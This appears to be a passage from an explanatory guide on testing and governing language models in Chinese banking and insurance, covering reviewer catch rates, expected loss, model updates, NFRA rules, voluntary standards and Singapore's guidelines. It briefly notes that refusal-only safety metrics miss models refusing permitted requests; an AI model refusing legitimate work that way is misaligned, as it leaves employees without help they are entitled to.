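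A firm that doesn't measure how many of a model's mistakes its reviewers catch may overestimate the number. Suppose a model gets 3% of answers wrong and its reviewers, who see mistakes every day, catch 60% of them. Then 1.2% of all answers are wrong and reach customers. The firm switches to a model that gets only 2% wrong, but the reviewers begin to trust it and catch only 20% of its mistakes. Customers now receive more wrong answers, 1.6% of the total, even though the model is more accurate.

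### After the launch

Expected loss can rise sharply while accuracy barely changes. Suppose the share of tax questions doubles to 1,000 out of 10,000 before the annual tax deadline. Model B's accuracy falls only from 94.75% to 94.5%, but its expected monthly loss almost doubles, to about 101,100 yuan. The firm should therefore monitor the number of questions and the error rate for each type, and have experts review a larger share of the answers where errors cost the most.

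The firm should also check the types of error when a model is updated. A new version might fix 30 routine errors a month and introduce 20 new tax errors. Its overall score would rise, but if half of all errors were caught, the firm would save 75 yuan and lose 20,000. Before switching, the firm should rerun its own cases and read every answer that changed from right to wrong. It should also keep the old version available in case the new one fails in use. If the supplier can change the model without notice, the firm may be able to detect changes by running a small set of fixed questions every day.

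The firm should test its privacy protections as well as have a privacy policy. It should check which customer details leave its own systems and how long a supplier keeps them. It can also put invented customers into a test database and try to get the assistant to reveal their details to the wrong person.

The firm can't test responsibility this way, but it can prepare for mistakes. Someone has to be in charge of the system and have the power to switch it off. For any disputed answer, that person should be able to retrieve the question, the documents the system found, the model version and the reviewer's decision. Without these records, the firm can't tell whether the model, the search tool or an employee made the mistake, and it may pay to fix the wrong problem.

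### What China's bank and insurance regulator requires

Several of these checks already appear in official Chinese texts. The National Financial Regulatory Administration (NFRA), which supervises banks and insurers, issued the most important of these texts on 18 June 2026. *Guiding Opinions on the Safe Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out 32 points on how these firms should use AI. Securities firms have a different regulator.

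Guiding opinions rank below laws and formal regulations in China, and some of the 32 points only encourage firms to do something. Other points are firm requirements, and the NFRA and its local offices will inspect firms and penalise violations. A bank would be unwise to treat these as advice:

- The firm's own risk management committee must approve every high-risk use before it starts. These include generative AI in fund transactions, asset valuation, credit approval, insurance underwriting, claims and risk management. Uses that directly affect customers' interests and the conclusion of a financial contract count too.
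- People must supervise the critical steps of a high-risk use and be able to intervene. The firm must define when it will shut the model down, and must have a backup system or a manual procedure.
- A person must review key decisions that affect customers' rights or have a material financial effect. If the firm can't explain a model well enough, the model may only assist in high-risk uses, and a person must make the final decision.
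- Firms may not use customers' names or their identity, phone or bank card numbers to train or improve generative models.
- Firms must report to the NFRA or a local office if they use generative AI in services to the public or in high-risk settings.

The tax assistant would probably fall under the last rule because it serves the public. It would also need the committee's approval, but only if its answers affect contracts, for example if customers use them to choose a pension product.

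The NFRA also expects firms to build their own sets of test cases and metrics covering a model's basic abilities, its usefulness for financial business, and its safety and reliability. Firms must test how a model performs on noisy or deliberately misleading input, and must monitor the model after launch. They must also have a strict internal procedure for assessing models from outside suppliers.

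The NFRA sensibly sets no pass mark, because an error rate that is harmless in routine questions may be ruinous in loan decisions. But it also sets no minimum share of errors that human reviewers must catch. A bank could comply with the human review rule by having an employee approve hundreds of answers an hour, which would do little to reduce losses from the model's errors.

Some requirements are unrelated to a model's performance. A generative model from an outside supplier must be on file with China's internet regulator. A bank therefore can't adopt GPT-4o or Claude, however high the model's FinEval score, unless that model has been filed.

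Privacy rules can also prevent a firm from using a good model, or at least from using it in a particular way. Under the NFRA's measures on data security, banks and insurers must collect no more personal information than the business purpose requires. They must also inform customers and get their consent before providing such information to outsiders. A bank that wants to send customers' questions to a supplier's servers has to determine whether this counts as providing personal information to an outsider.

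### Three voluntary standards

Three other Chinese texts cover testing in more detail, but firms don't have to follow them. One is a recommended national standard, as the "T" in its number indicates. The other two are group standards, which industry associations publish for voluntary use. A bank could still make them binding on a supplier by writing them into a contract.

The national standard, GB/T 45288.2—2025, is part of the Standardization Administration of China's *Artificial intelligence—Large-scale model* (2025) and covers models for all industries. It requires at least 200 test items for each ability, and the tester runs the test three times and averages the results. Two hundred tax questions are enough to tell a 30% error rate from a 10% one, but far too few to tell 1% from 0.1%, since the tester would expect two errors at 1% and probably none at 0.1%.

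According to an appendix, accuracy is unreliable when the categories in a test differ greatly in size. For example, if 20 out of 1,000 loan applicants will default, a model that approves everyone is 98% accurate but misses every bad loan. The appendix also gives the formula for recall, the share of relevant cases that a model finds. If the bank is looking for bad loans, this model's recall is zero.

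Other parts of the standard suit finance less well. Human markers rate long answers from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including truthfulness. An answer with small errors in details such as years and figures can still get 4 for truthfulness. That is reasonable for general chat, but a financial firm should use a stricter scale, because the year may be the whole answer to a question about a tax deadline.

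Under the national standard, a model should take the tests of more advanced abilities only after passing the basic ones, but the standard sets no passing score. The simpler of two possible explanations is that no single score would make sense for every industry. The other is that model developers such as Baidu, Huawei Cloud and Alibaba Cloud helped draft the standard, and a common passing score might have excluded some of their products.

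The Sichuan Financial Society's *Evaluation guide for Large Language Model in financial applications* (2025) is closer to what a bank needs. The society published it in December 2025 with a payments association and its counterpart in Chongqing, to help financial institutions in the region choose between models. It has 53 test items in 13 groups, ranging from response speed and figure extraction to privacy and tool use. Each item comes with a suggested procedure, sample prompts and a metric.

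Some of the suggestions would also improve the public benchmarks. One is to have the model write credit risk reports on two customers with the same finances but a different age or home region. If the reports differ in substance, the model may be treating one group unfairly, which a single exam question can't reveal. Another group of items measures whether a model gives the same figures and conclusions when asked the same question again. The drafters recommend five to ten rounds of testing. An average over three runs can hide inconsistent answers, and a customer usually gets only one of them.

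The metric for harmful requests is weaker because it is only the share that the model refuses. As with CNFinBench's safety tests, a bank should add permitted requests, ideally ones that sound suspicious, such as a question from an employee who has to detect money laundering about how launderers hide their funds.

The guide also includes items such as rich vocabulary and the ability to explain finance through analogies. These may matter for a marketing assistant, but a firm that averaged all 53 items would give vocabulary as much weight as factual accuracy. The drafters instead advise firms to choose the groups of items that suit their purpose. They set no minimum score in the main text. They also rule out using customers' personal information and transaction data directly, so a bank that wants to test models on its own cases should first remove or replace the identifying details.

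The Zhongguancun Fintech Industry Development Alliance's *Reference Framework for Trustworthy Application of Large-scale Models in Finance* (2025) covers the system around the model. Ant Group, which makes finance-tuned models, proposed it, and several banks and securities firms helped write it. The drafters argue that better models alone won't remove made-up facts and misread instructions, so firms should also use fixed procedures around the model, much as a surgeon or a pilot uses a checklist.

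In such a system, the firm first writes a business process as a series of small steps. Ordinary software does the calculations and database queries, and the model handles only the steps that require language. At important points, the system checks the result before going on. It can do this in several ways:

- apply a fixed rule, for example that a benefit recipient's age must be between 0 and 150;
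- have a model work backwards from the answer to the question, and compare the result with the real question;
- give several models the same task and compare their answers;
- run a calculation through separate software.

If a check fails, the system tries again with the error pointed out, then switches to a simpler method, and finally passes the case to a person.

These checks reduce *u* in the expected loss. The drafters justify them by saying that checking an answer is usually much easier than producing one. That holds for a balance sheet, where the checker only has to see whether it balances, but it is less convincing for tax advice, where the checker has to know the rule that the model got wrong. Comparing several models helps only if they make different mistakes, and FinEval's three checkers have the same weakness. Models that learned an outdated rule from the same websites may all give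 the same wrong answer.

The Zhongguancun framework also has the most useful advice on deployment. A firm should test each process on real business cases and use it at scale only if the results meet acceptance criteria set in advance. It should specify which version of the model each process uses. It should also retest its models regularly, return to an earlier version when a new one causes problems, and cut off a model automatically if its results fall outside preset limits. Each firm sets its own criteria and limits, so this standard has no general pass mark either.

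### Singapore, Britain and the United States

Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued its final guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* that they cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI. According to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), they set out what supervisors expect, and firms can adapt their approach to their own risks. A common pass mark for models would not fit well with that flexibility.

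Firms have some time to prepare. According to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the parts on oversight and risk management systems apply from October 2027, and those on controls over a system's life cycle apply from October 2028. When MAS proposed the guidelines in 2025, it listed testing, monitoring and change management among the life-cycle controls in its press release on Mondo Visione, so the expectations on testing will probably be among the last to apply.

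China's NFRA holds that whoever uses AI is responsible for it. Singapore's MAS likewise holds financial institutions accountable for AI that other companies develop or run for them, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). A firm therefore cannot defend itself with a supplier's benchmark score if the model misleads a customer. The two regulators differ more on how to identify high-risk uses. The NFRA names many of them itself, while Singapore's 2025 proposal would have firms rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it.

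Before language models became common in finance, British and American supervisors were already asking banks to test their models. The US Federal Reserve's guidance of 2011 and the Bank of England's principles of 2023 cover bank models in general, such as those for credit risk. Both call for validation by people independent of a model's developers and for monitoring while the model is in use, but neither sets a minimum score.

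Agents may need more specific guidance, because an agent can move money or change a record before anyone reads its answer. Tan reports that MAS will consult the industry in 2027 about what further guidance on agents would be useful.
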